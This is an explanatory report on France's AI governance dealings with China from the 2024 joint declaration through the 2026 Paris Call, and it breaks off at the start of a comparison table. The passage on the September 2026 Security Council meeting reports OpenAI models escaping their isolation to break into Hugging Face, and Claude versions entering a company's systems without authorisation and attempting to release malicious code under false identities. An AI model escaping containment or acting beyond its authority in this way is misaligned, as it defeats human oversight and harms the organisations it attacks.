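# France's engagement with China on AI governance under Macron

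## What did France and China agree on AI in May 2024?

In May 2024, during Xi Jinping's state visit to France, French President Emmanuel Macron and the Chinese president issued a joint declaration on artificial intelligence and global governance. It covers AI governance, meaning the rules, standards and institutions that guide how people develop and use AI. The declaration states the two governments' intentions but does not legally bind them. It was an early step in France's dealings with China on AI, which included the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 and continue into 2026. These dealings are an example of separate engagement, in which a European government talks to China about AI directly rather than through the United States or the European Union.

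### Background

Since 2019 the EU has described China as at once a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival. "Systemic rival" refers to China's promotion of a model of government at odds with the EU's own. A member state can emphasise whichever label suits the subject, and all three plausibly apply to AI.

Macron wants Europe to have strategic autonomy, the ability to act without depending on the United States or China. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, Pouget (2024) connects this aim with the Gaullist tradition in French foreign policy and with Macron's repeated calls for a multipolar world and a European "third way".

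The 2024 declaration was quite ordinary in form but new in subject, since none of the long joint declarations France and China had issued before included a point on AI. The January 2018 declaration has 27 points, published in Xinhua's *Joint Declaration between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (2018). The declaration of 25 March 2019 on multilateralism has 37, and the closest to AI is a paragraph on responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, in the translation published as IGSD's *Joint Declaration Between the French Republic and the People's Republic of China* (2019). The closest reference in an action plan that November was to "technologies of the future", according to the French Embassy in the UK's *France and China agree joint cooperation action plan* (2019). The April 2023 declaration has 51 points, published in full by a Shanghai news site as Kankanews' *中华人民共和国和法兰西共和国联合声明*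 (2023). The two closest to AI continue a dialogue on cyber affairs and promise Chinese firms fair treatment when they apply for licences in France, including for 5G.

France was the only European party to the 2024 AI declaration with China. In earlier talks with Xi, Macron had been joined by other European leaders. The German chancellor Angela Merkel and the European Commission's president Jean-Claude Juncker met with them in Paris the day after the March 2019 declaration, according to DW's *Xi, Merkel, Macron and Juncker meet in Paris* (2019).

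Both governments had already taken public positions on AI. In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries, including France and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. AI safety is the part of AI governance concerned with preventing serious harm. The summit concentrated on misuse and loss of control of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. On 18 October, China had published its Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum, and the French Treasury treats it as the formal statement of Chinese positions. In the English version (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023), China calls on countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security" and asks AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to.

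### The ten points

Accounts differ on the date of the declaration. Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) and the law firm Akin Gump's *France and China Sign Joint Declaration on AI* (2024) date it to Monday 6 May, while the state broadcaster CGTN (2024) dates it to Tuesday 7 May. Xi and Macron held their talks on the 6th and the visit ended on the 7th, which probably explains the discrepancy. The later date is better supported because the two governments used it in a joint statement of December 2025, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published.

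The full Chinese text, in Kankanews' *中华人民共和国和法兰西共和国关于人工智能和全球治理的联合声明* (2024), has a preamble and ten numbered points. Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024) calls the points "sub-agreements", but half of them contain no commitment to act.

| Point | What the two governments put their names to | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI matters for development and innovation; promoting its development and safety, with suitable international governance, is essential | Shared principle |
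| 2 | They will take effective measures against AI's potential and actual risks and strengthen global governance | Promise to act, no act named |
| 3 | They will deepen discussion of how to govern AI internationally, with flexible rules that still protect personal data, users, and people whose works AI systems use | Promise to talk |
| 4 | They support safe, reliable and trustworthy AI and "AI for good", and will work through the UN to make governance frameworks compatible | Promise to talk |
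| 5 | AI's opportunities and risks are global; cooperation should serve security, stability, sovereignty and fundamental rights | Shared principle |
| 6 | They welcome the Bletchley Declaration; China is willing to join France's 2025 AI summit and its preparation; China invites France to its 2024 conference in Shanghai | Concrete act |
| 7 | States, developing ones above all, should get help to build up their cyber defences, including against threats linked to AI | Promise to act, no act named |
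| 8 | AI must serve the public interest, and states' use of it must accord with the UN Charter; poorer countries need more AI capacity | Shared principle |
| 9 | AI should be accessible to everyone and respect many languages and cultures | Shared principle |
| 10 | AI will change work profoundly; both countries are thinking critically about how | Shared principle |

The declaration contains language familiar to both governments. The Chinese wording of "AI for good" in point 4 appears word for word in China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and the concern for sovereignty in point 5 also appears there. Points 9 and 10 seem to reflect French concerns. Pouget recounts that a commission on AI appointed by the French government had called for attention to three broad risks: concentration of power over AI systems, disruption of work, and the erasure of languages and cultures. The declaration has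 a point each on work and languages but none on concentration of power.

Some of the agreement's wording is ambiguous. The Chinese term *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and translations of point 1 differ. Xinhua's version has the two countries promoting the "development and security" of AI, whereas Agence Europe's *France and China want to continue their cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) has "development and safety". Officials worried about accidents and officials worried about hostile states could therefore both accept point 1. Point 5 includes both sovereignty and fundamental rights but doesn't indicate which should take priority when a government invokes sovereignty to limit those rights.

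Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who took part in the drafting, was more positive about the text. In Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance*, Zeng described it as reflecting alignment on ethics, safety, security and governance "at a fundamental level", and as a foundation for practical cooperation. The two countries certainly agree on general propositions, but practical cooperation depends almost wholly on point 6.

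That point contains the only acts on AI that an outsider could later verify. China invited France to the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) reported that the conference opened in Shanghai on 4 July 2024 with a speech by China's premier, Li Qiang. The text doesn't explicitly mention a French invitation, but China "is willing" to take part in the summit France was to host in 2025 and in the preparations for it, which presupposes that France had asked. Taking part in the preparations matters more than attending, since hosts and their partners settle most of a summit's text beforehand. China later signed the 2025 summit statement, according to the list of signatories from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

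The preamble contains one more concrete item, unrelated to AI. China undertook to keep attending the follow-up meetings of a 2023 Paris summit on development finance and to study the pact France had promoted there. The "global governance" in the title partly refers to this.

### One pledge, made checkable

Point 2 is the most important part of the declaration for AI safety. In Xinhua's English version, France and China pledge "effective measures to address the potential and actual risks" of AI.

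The first difficulty would be knowing which risks France and China meant. They mention cyber threats, harm to workers and the loss of linguistic diversity elsewhere in the text, but point 2 does not list any risks, and a measure against any one of these would arguably satisfy it. A usable pledge would name the danger, such as a model helping an amateur break into a power grid's control system.

The declaration makes no ministry, laboratory or joint committee responsible for the work. An obvious candidate on the Chinese side appeared only in February 2025, when leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association at the Paris summit, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). France has included such arrangements in other texts. Its AI statement with Japan sets up a high-level dialogue between the two governments, according to the summary in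 Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI分野の協力に関する日仏共同声明（概要）*. France and China now have a working group on climate, which first met in Beijing on 20 May 2026, as the French Foreign Ministry's *France-China Working Group on Addressing Climate and Environmental Challenges* (2026) records.

Point 2 also sets no deadline, so the pledge can never be called late, and it makes no provision for evidence that the pledge has been kept. The natural evidence would be shared test results, with a French and a Chinese team running the same trial on the same models and comparing their findings. Beijing was familiar with the idea of testing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said at the 2025 Paris summit that the Global AI Governance Initiative calls for systems to test and evaluate AI by level of risk (Fu, in *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*).

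Under a hypothetical checkable commitment, a named French laboratory and a named Chinese one would each test the same three models for the ability to help an amateur attack a power grid, and would exchange their results by 1 May 2025. The commitment could still be non-binding, but a member of parliament could ask on 2 May whether the tests and the exchange had taken place.

The May 2024 declaration on AI names neither a body nor a year for addressing AI risk. Declarations by heads of state tend to be general, but the same two presidents have been more specific on other subjects. Their 2023 declaration welcomed an order for 160 Airbus aircraft and the registration of 15 pork exporters. *Highlights of the four joint statements released by China and France* (Zhao, 2024) notes that, in a statement on agriculture from the May 2024 visit, France backed China's entry into the International Organization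 of Vine and Wine that same year.

### What the text leaves out

None of the declaration's ten points mentions military use of AI. The closest passages are the reference to international security in point 5 and the requirement in point 8 that states use AI in keeping with the UN Charter, which restricts the use of force. The omission is odd because China already had wording on the subject. In the Chinese original of the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, China urges all countries, and major powers in particular, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. France discusses military AI in its statement with Japan. The declaration does not show why the two governments did not address the subject together.

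The declaration also doesn't mention export controls, although the United States was by then restricting sales of advanced chips to China and Xi raised the general issue in Paris. It doesn't address state surveillance either, where one would expect a European government and a systemic rival to disagree most. The two governments call for protection of personal data in point 3 and respect for fundamental rights in point 5, but neither point limits how a state may use AI to watch its own population.

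The joint declaration touches on frontier models and their testing only by welcoming the Bletchley Declaration, which both countries had signed six months earlier, so this added no new commitment. France's own position may explain much of this. Pouget writes that France signed international warnings about advanced AI while playing them down. The government's AI commission largely dismissed the gravest risks as hype and suspected that they were being used to justify barriers to entry that favoured big American firms. It saw an American rule on reporting the training of powerful models by foreigners as an attempt to slow those foreigners down and spy on them. Given this advice, the French government had little reason to press China for a paragraph on frontier testing.

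The AI declaration does not mention the EU, a less noticed gap. The 2019 declaration has four points on the EU and its relations with China, and the 2023 declaration also has one. The omission came just before EU ministers were due to approve the AI Act, the bloc's main law on the technology, at a meeting planned for 21 May 2024 (Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2024)). Only point 4, which promises to make governance frameworks compatible, could cover the Act, though it does not name it.

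France and China also appealed to shared interests without claiming common values. By contrast, the AI declaration that Macron signed with Canada in September 2024 described the two countries' cooperation as "based on shared values" (Government of Canada, 2024).

### What each government stood to gain

AI was a small part of Xi's visit, which was largely about trade. In a press statement published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), Xi cited 18 cooperation agreements between government agencies in areas including aviation, agriculture, people-to-people exchanges, green development and small business. On AI governance, he promised to "enhance dialogue".

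*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with French President Emmanuel Macron* (2024), a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, should be read as China's account of Macron's position. According to the summary, Macron wanted to sell more French farm products to China, welcomed investment by Chinese high-tech firms, promised not to discriminate against Chinese companies, and opposed "any logic of bloc confrontation". He also said France would stay in close contact with China on global questions, including AI, climate and biodiversity.

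The more specific benefit for France was Chinese support for the AI summit it was to host in Paris nine months later, where it wanted to shift the international conversation from danger towards openness and innovation. Pouget thought France was well placed to do this, partly because China and India found it "a more reliable and less judgmental partner" than Washington or Brussels, and cited the May declaration as an example. China's early promise to attend and help prepare made the summit more likely to look global rather than Western. It also gave France an example of its strategic autonomy in a field where American companies lead. Pouget warned that other countries would want proof that France's talk of openness was more than a way to protect its own AI firms, such as Mistral.

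Xi's aims were broader, according to the same Chinese summary. He asked France to help prevent "a new cold war or bloc confrontation" and to oppose "decoupling and cutting off supply chains". He also hoped France would export more high-tech goods, and named AI as one field where business cooperation should grow. None of this is in the AI declaration. But the declaration gave China useful evidence that the West did not have a single line on AI and China, since a leading EU state had signed a text that used Chinese phrases and gave the UN a central role.

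The declaration's significance is debatable. Simmons & Simmons called it China's first signed commitment to cooperate with a major Western nation on AI policy and governance. This is true only of bilateral texts, because China had already signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside many Western governments. On 14 May, a week after Xi left France, American officials held their own talks with Chinese officials in Geneva on AI risk. The American delegation came from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, while the Chinese delegation came from six bodies, including the foreign ministry and the internet regulator (Watson, 2024, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*).

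## Why did China sign the 2025 Paris summit statement when the United States and Britain did not?

China signed the 2025 summit statement because it had to give up almost nothing to do so and the text restated positions Beijing already held. The Trump administration objected to heavy regulation of AI and reportedly to the statement's language on inclusion and sustainability. The British government found the text too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The statement, issued on 11 February 2025, is non-binding and was signed by 58 countries, so China's signature is weak evidence of a special understanding with France.

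### The summit and China's envoy

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It followed the Bletchley summit and a May 2024 summit in Seoul. Governments, companies, universities and civil society groups from over 100 countries took part. The title no longer included the word "safety". According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity rather than risk management.

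China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier and member of the Communist Party's 24-member Politburo, as Xi Jinping's special representative. Concordia AI contrasts this with the Bletchley summit, to which China sent only a vice minister. Zhang came at France's invitation, and China had already said in the 2024 joint declaration that it was willing to attend.

In his speech on 10 February, Zhang offered to work with other countries to promote AI development, safeguard security and share the results, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). His specific offers were invitations for developers to attend a conference in Shanghai later that month and, as CGTN (2025) reported, for all parties to attend the 2025 World AI Conference there.

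According to Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, Zhang met Macron that day and told him China was ready to carry out the "important consensus" the two countries had reached. The agency reported that Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and said France firmly upheld strategic autonomy and was willing to strengthen dialogue and cooperation with China. Even in this account, Macron made no specific promise about AI.

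### What the signatories agreed

The English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration
- encouraging uses of AI that are good for work and labour markets
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
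- reinforcing international cooperation, so that governance is better coordinated

A footnote in the Élysée's English release of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the statement to civilian uses of AI, as at the previous summits.

Alongside the priorities, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, Nigeria and Morocco launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support shared data, computing power, audits and training. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and recognised the need for a network of observatories on AI and jobs.

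The platform is the most substantial of these, but a country could sign the statement without joining it, and China was not a founding member. Italy signed but reserved its decision on the platform because "there are not enough details about it available", according to a note attached to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The statement does not require a government to test models, report on them or restrict its developers.

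### How many signed

The official French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Canadian copy lists the same 60.

Press figures for the number of signatories differ for fairly mundane reasons. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives "60 countries", counting the two organisations as countries. The list in the Élysée's English release has 73 lines. It repeats Estonia, leaves out Cambodia, and adds bodies such as UNESCO, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters reported that the Élysée said more countries might sign in the hours after the event, which may explain why Cambodia appeared later.

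The EU signed as a body, and all 27 member states also signed individually. In a written vote that closed on 6 February, they all agreed that the European Commission should endorse the statement "on behalf of the Union".

The vote also shows that the text was settled early. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the draft circulated to member states on 7 February, is nearly identical to the final version. Zhang did not travel to France until 9 February, so his meeting with Macron probably had little effect on the wording.

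### China's reasons

The day after the summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that signing the statement showed China's "positive attitude toward promoting development and global governance of AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, 2025).

Guo also claimed that the statement compliments China twice, but only one of the compliments is in the text. The signatories list the 2025 World AI Conference among the next "AI milestones", along with meetings in Kigali and elsewhere. Guo said they also praised China's work on a UN resolution, but they only acknowledge "United Nations General Assembly Resolutions" in a long list of initiatives, without naming any country.

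Still, the text suited China. Another spokesperson, Lin Jian, said before the summit that China wanted to promote the UN's Global Digital Compact, Reuters reported. The signatories reaffirmed two projects from that compact, a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. They also stressed the need to help developing countries build AI capacity. According to Cao (2025), in *China pursues AI to benefit all*, more than 140 countries supported the China-led UN resolution on this subject in July 2024.

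China also had a commercial interest in signing. The signatories favoured open AI models, which others can download and adapt, and many of the leading developers of such models are Chinese, including DeepSeek, which had released its R1 model weeks before the summit. The signatories also agreed that open models should comply with each country's own framework, a condition close to the demand in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative that suppliers respect national sovereignty and laws.

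The human rights passages were the awkward ones for Beijing. The signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based" and called for reflection on human rights law and gender equality. But China had accepted a reference to fundamental rights in 2024, and neither text provided a way to check compliance. The Paris statement also has no passage on state surveillance.

### The American refusal

The United States did not immediately give a reason for refusing to sign, so the best guide to its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February. Vance had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" (Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He wanted American technology to remain the world's standard and stay free of "ideological bias". He directed much of his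 criticism at the EU, particularly its rules on online content and data protection.

Vance then warned against partnering with authoritarian regimes, which he said "never pays off in the long-term". Some had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, he said, and partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would try to seize its information infrastructure. He did not name China in this passage, but his examples were cheap, subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment.

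Vance's remark was a warning to governments like Macron's, but it doesn't explain the American refusal to sign very well. He was talking about buying technology from such regimes, and the statement did not commit anyone to buy anything. The United States had also signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China in 2023, under the previous president.

The statement's wording is a more likely cause of the American refusal than China's presence. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) cites reports that the Americans had raised concerns about the statement, including its references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". A television report transcribed by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance points to the references to diversity, gender and disinformation. Vance attacked "ideological bias" in AI and European rules on misinformation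 in his speech, which is consistent with these objections. China's presence may have made it easier to refuse, but the administration had enough other reasons.

Guo responded mildly when asked about Vance's remarks and the missing American signature. He said China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference" and "overstretching the concept of national security", but did not criticise the United States by name.

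### The British refusal

The British government explained its decision more plainly, saying it agreed with much of the statement but felt that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Two ministers repeated these reasons, Lord Vallance in Parliament two weeks later and Baroness Twycross (2025) in a letter that July. Downing Street denied following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest".

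The text supports both complaints. The statement does not discuss national security, and the final version was even vaguer on governance than the draft. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, co-chairs of a working group of 29 states, along with companies and other organisations, says the group had spent seven months trying to map the field. The draft said the signatories had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the final text they merely take note of discussions in international forums.

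But a government can sign a vague text and ask for a better one later. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not boycotting the French initiative. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners.

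It is hard to tell how much the American position influenced Britain's decision. British officials had an obvious motive to avoid a public split with a new administration, and both refusals became known on the same day. But their stated objection was nearly the opposite of Vance's, since they wanted more on security while he thought governments worried too much about safety. Britain later signed the 2026 Paris Call on AI safety and security, which is consistent with its explanation.

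### Did France win China over?

Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, wrote that France and India were able to "secure" Beijing's signature, which surprised some observers. There is some evidence that France deserves credit. China sent a much more senior official to Paris than to Bletchley. The Chinese companies Baidu and Lenovo also became founding members of a coalition for sustainable AI that France had launched with two UN agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*.

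The signature itself is much weaker evidence. If China had made a concession to France, the text would probably contain something that Beijing disliked and that had consequences. The human rights language has no consequences, and most of the rest was already Chinese policy. China had also signed at Bletchley, where Britain was the host and the subject was catastrophic risk, a more uncomfortable one. It would very likely have signed the Paris text even if another country had hosted the summit.

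The United States and Britain were unusual in not signing. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada all signed, as China did, and few people would take their signatures as a sign of closeness to Beijing. India co-chaired the summit, so if anyone deserves credit for persuading China, it is not France alone.

Some Chinese attendees were shocked by Vance's attack on European regulation because they had assumed that Washington and Brussels were aligned. Some speculated that the rift might help China work with the EU, but Geopolitechs reports that most remained sceptical because of the deep ideological and policy differences between China and the EU.

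### The complaint about safety

The statement has little on AI safety. The signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They commit to keep addressing only one specific risk, the risk to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or manipulated content. At Bletchley, governments including China's had acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models.

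Concordia AI, based in Beijing, wrote that the summit had succeeded in emphasising development and cooperation but failed to achieve concrete safety protocols like those of Bletchley and Seoul. *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) also reported that discussion of AI risks had been sidelined. The television report transcribed at Tsinghua went further and said the statement ignored the Bletchley consensus on smarter-than-human AI.

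The organisers argued that safety belonged in a wider agenda. Singh and Verdier's working group covered safety frameworks, technical standards and ethics guidelines. Macron defended regulation in his closing address, arguing that without trust people would reject AI: "We need a trustworthy AI". This is a reasonable answer to Vance, but it does not address the complaint of people who wanted agreed tests or limits for frontier models.

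Vance and the French were closer on safety than the US refusal to sign suggests. Vance said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The French government's AI commission had expressed much the same suspicion a year earlier.

Chinese companies did take part in one practical step on safety. At the Seoul summit, AI developers including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI had promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures. Two more Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined at the time of the Paris summit. Geopolitechs notes that the organisers added them to a list on the official website two days before the summit, without a public announcement.

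### The Chinese side events

Chinese experts were more open about AI's dangers at the side events. On 10 February Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, spoke at a Tony Blair Institute forum alongside Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report. Asked why China had no AI safety institute, Fu replied that it had set up an equivalent network with government support. She named geopolitical interference as a third level of safety concern, after the risks from AI's applications and its development, and blamed it on American efforts to block China's technological progress.

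Fu also argued that making models open, despite the risks, helps people find and fix flaws quickly. Bengio warned that bad actors could misuse open models, though he agreed that openness makes problems easier to identify.

The network Fu had in mind was the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. Its members presented it at an official summit side event on 11 February, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who chaired the event, introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and cited the 2024 joint declaration as part of the background. The official list of side events described the association similarly, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety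 institute?*.

A document the association shared there is much more specific about safety than the statement China signed the same day. It proposes that scientists and governments agree on "red lines" for AI, and on when a system's potential to cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival should trigger an early warning. It also calls for the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), includes an excerpt.

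These proposals are not Chinese government policy, and the association's exact relationship with the government is unclear. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at the association, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and has over 100 staff. Several of the association's members test AI models themselves, but its main function is to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backed it mainly to have a place in international discussions.

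Even so, the side events make it hard to blame China alone for the summit statement's thin safety language. Singer and colleagues note that when France announced its own counterpart to an AI safety institute in January 2025, it did not discuss whether advanced AI might be difficult to control. Their examples of earlier contact with Chinese institutions on safety also come from outside France. Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the association, to try to provoke failures in AI systems, and Britain's institute had approached Chinese organisations before the British government declined to sign in Paris.

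## What have the French–Chinese talks on AI produced since?

The talks have mainly led to further discussion. France and China have raised AI at several high-level meetings since the Paris summit, but there is no public sign of a standing body on AI or a shared technical result, such as a joint test of a model. France's most specific text on AI safety from this period is the 2026 Paris Call, whose published signatories include neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company.

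In February 2025, China took part in the Paris summit, keeping the most easily checked promise of the 2024 joint declaration. The remaining promises were vaguer: to act on AI's risks, to keep discussing its governance, and to make governance frameworks compatible. Further meetings are enough to keep the promise of discussion, but acting on risks or making frameworks compatible would normally require a permanent group of officials or joint technical work.

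### The state visit of December 2025

During Macron's state visit to China from 3 to 5 December 2025, he and Xi issued a joint statement on global governance, available in English as the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025). Its preamble cites the 2024 AI declaration, along with the declarations of 2019 and 2023, as a basis for the new text, but none of its five points is about AI.

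The points cover the UN's authority, reform of the UN and world trade, a Chinese initiative on global governance, economic coordination, and the two countries' plans for 2026. They do not mention AI, though it would have fitted easily into the passages on the UN, since the two governments had said in 2024 that they would work on AI governance there. The governments left the AI declaration in place but did not add to it.

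In the third point, France "attaches importance to and appreciates" China's Global Governance Initiative. This proposal about international institutions is much more general than the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and separate from it, despite the similar name. France's appreciation of the broader proposal is not an endorsement of China's positions on AI.

The fifth point looked more promising. France, which was to chair the G7 in 2026, said it aimed to involve China and other large emerging countries in a coordinated response to the world's economic problems. France then brought AI to the G7 summit in Évian, where heads of state and government met the leaders of AI laboratories on 17 June 2026, according to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026). But China is not a G7 member, and France's December 2025 offer to involve it concerned the economy.

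### Shanghai and China's proposed organisation

In 2024 China invited France to its annual AI conference in Shanghai. Xi spoke at the opening of the 2026 conference on 17 July. According to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping présente quatre observations sur le développement et la gouvernance de l'IA* (2026), he called for open source and open cooperation, for AI that always stays under human control, for respect for the diversity of cultures, and for closer alignment of governance rules and technical standards, with an important role for the UN.

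Much of this overlaps with the 2024 declaration, which also has passages on culture, the UN and compatible frameworks, but Xi was speaking to a much wider audience. Euronews' *Xi appelle à une coopération mondiale sur l'IA* (2026) describes the speech as an attempt to rally developing countries around Beijing's AI strategy in the face of American restrictions. Xi also asked all parties not to stretch the concept of national security too far in AI. Xinhua's summary mentions no French role in the conference.

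It doesn't mention the World AI Cooperation Organization either. China proposed this intergovernmental body in 2025, and French membership would give the two governments the standing forum on AI that they lack. France's position on it is unclear. French officials praised China's "global initiatives" in general terms in the December 2025 statement and again in October 2026, but that praise doesn't amount to support for the organisation. France might well hesitate, since it has argued for making common rules on AI within the UN, and a separate Chinese-led body could compete with that.

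### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and used it to call a high-level meeting on AI and international security. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article in the journal Le Grand Continent. In July, OpenAI models had got around the protections meant to isolate them from the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a French-American platform for sharing AI models. In other incidents, versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without authorisation and tried to release malicious code using false identities. Barrot wrote that France considered the risk serious enough to bring to the Council, and that it would be naive to think governments knew of every such incident.

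The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face all spoke, as did Yoshua Bengio. Barrot, who was chairing, said that AI's capabilities should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control its risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and to set up a global governance mechanism, Xinhua reported. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control AI.

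China's ambassador, Fu Cong, gave equal weight to development and safety, as Chinese officials usually do. According to the Shanghai business outlet Yicai, which cites Chinese state television, he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address AI's risks, and for a firm response to its misuse by terrorists and organised crime. He also spoke about military AI, which the two presidents had left out of their 2024 declaration. He said that countries should avoid miscalculation and arms races, and that humans should always make the final decision.

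France and China held fairly similar views on the need to cooperate against AI's risks, more similar than those of Barrot and Kratsios. But Fu also said that every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, and complained that exclusive "small circles" were forcing states to take sides and splitting technical standards. He probably meant Washington, although a safety agreement among a few mostly Western governments could draw the same criticism.

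The meeting is weak evidence of what the bilateral talks have achieved. China has a permanent seat on the Council and would have spoken regardless of its relations with France. Xinhua also reported only speeches and no decision.

Bengio spoke as co-chair of the UN's independent scientific panel on AI. The panel does count as follow-up to the 2025 summit statement, in which France, China and the other signatories reaffirmed what was then only a plan to create it. It is the closest thing to a standing body that both governments have supported, but it belongs to the UN, and dozens of other countries backed it too.

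### The Datong talks

On 10 October 2026 Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, met Macron's diplomatic adviser, Emmanuel Bonne, in the northern Chinese city of Datong for the 28th round of the two countries' regular strategic dialogue. Xinhua's *La Chine et la France tiennent leur 28e dialogue stratégique* (2026) gives China's account of the talks.

AI comes up once in it, when Wang said China was ready to keep strengthening cooperation in traditional fields such as aviation, space and nuclear energy, and to extend it to newer ones, including advanced manufacturing, green development and AI. He immediately added that China hoped France would give political support to Chinese companies investing there. AI is treated here as an industry in which the two countries might do business, much as it was when Xi raised it in Paris in 2024. There is nothing about risks, testing or the incidents that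 had led France to call the Security Council meeting less than three weeks earlier.

Bonne's reported remarks do not mention AI. He promised Chinese companies a predictable business environment, welcomed China's global initiatives and said the EU did not want a trade war. He may have said more, since Chinese summaries of such meetings tend to leave out what Beijing finds unhelpful. But Wang's side, which wrote the summary, had every reason to mention any joint AI project, or any AI working group like the existing one on climate.

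### The 2026 Paris Call

A month after Datong, Macron brought together governments, AI companies and researchers for a meeting on AI and security, with some joining by video. He spoke of "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), whereas in 2025 he had wanted to turn the conversation towards opportunity. The summer's incidents are the most likely reason for the change, and they involved American companies rather than Chinese ones.

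The talks produced a non-binding declaration, which the Élysée published in English as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories make three main commitments.

The first is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from AI's growing autonomy, including loss of control. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

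The second concerns responsibility. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use. They also acknowledge the danger that people will strip the safeguards from open models. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

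The third is to share information and give early warning. Companies and governments are to use common categories for incidents and tell one another promptly about serious ones, including cases where humans lose control of an AI system. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

This is much more precise than the 2025 summit statement. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomed that statement's reference to information integrity but warned that it lacked concrete measures. The table compares the two texts.

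| | 2025 summit statement | 2026 Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
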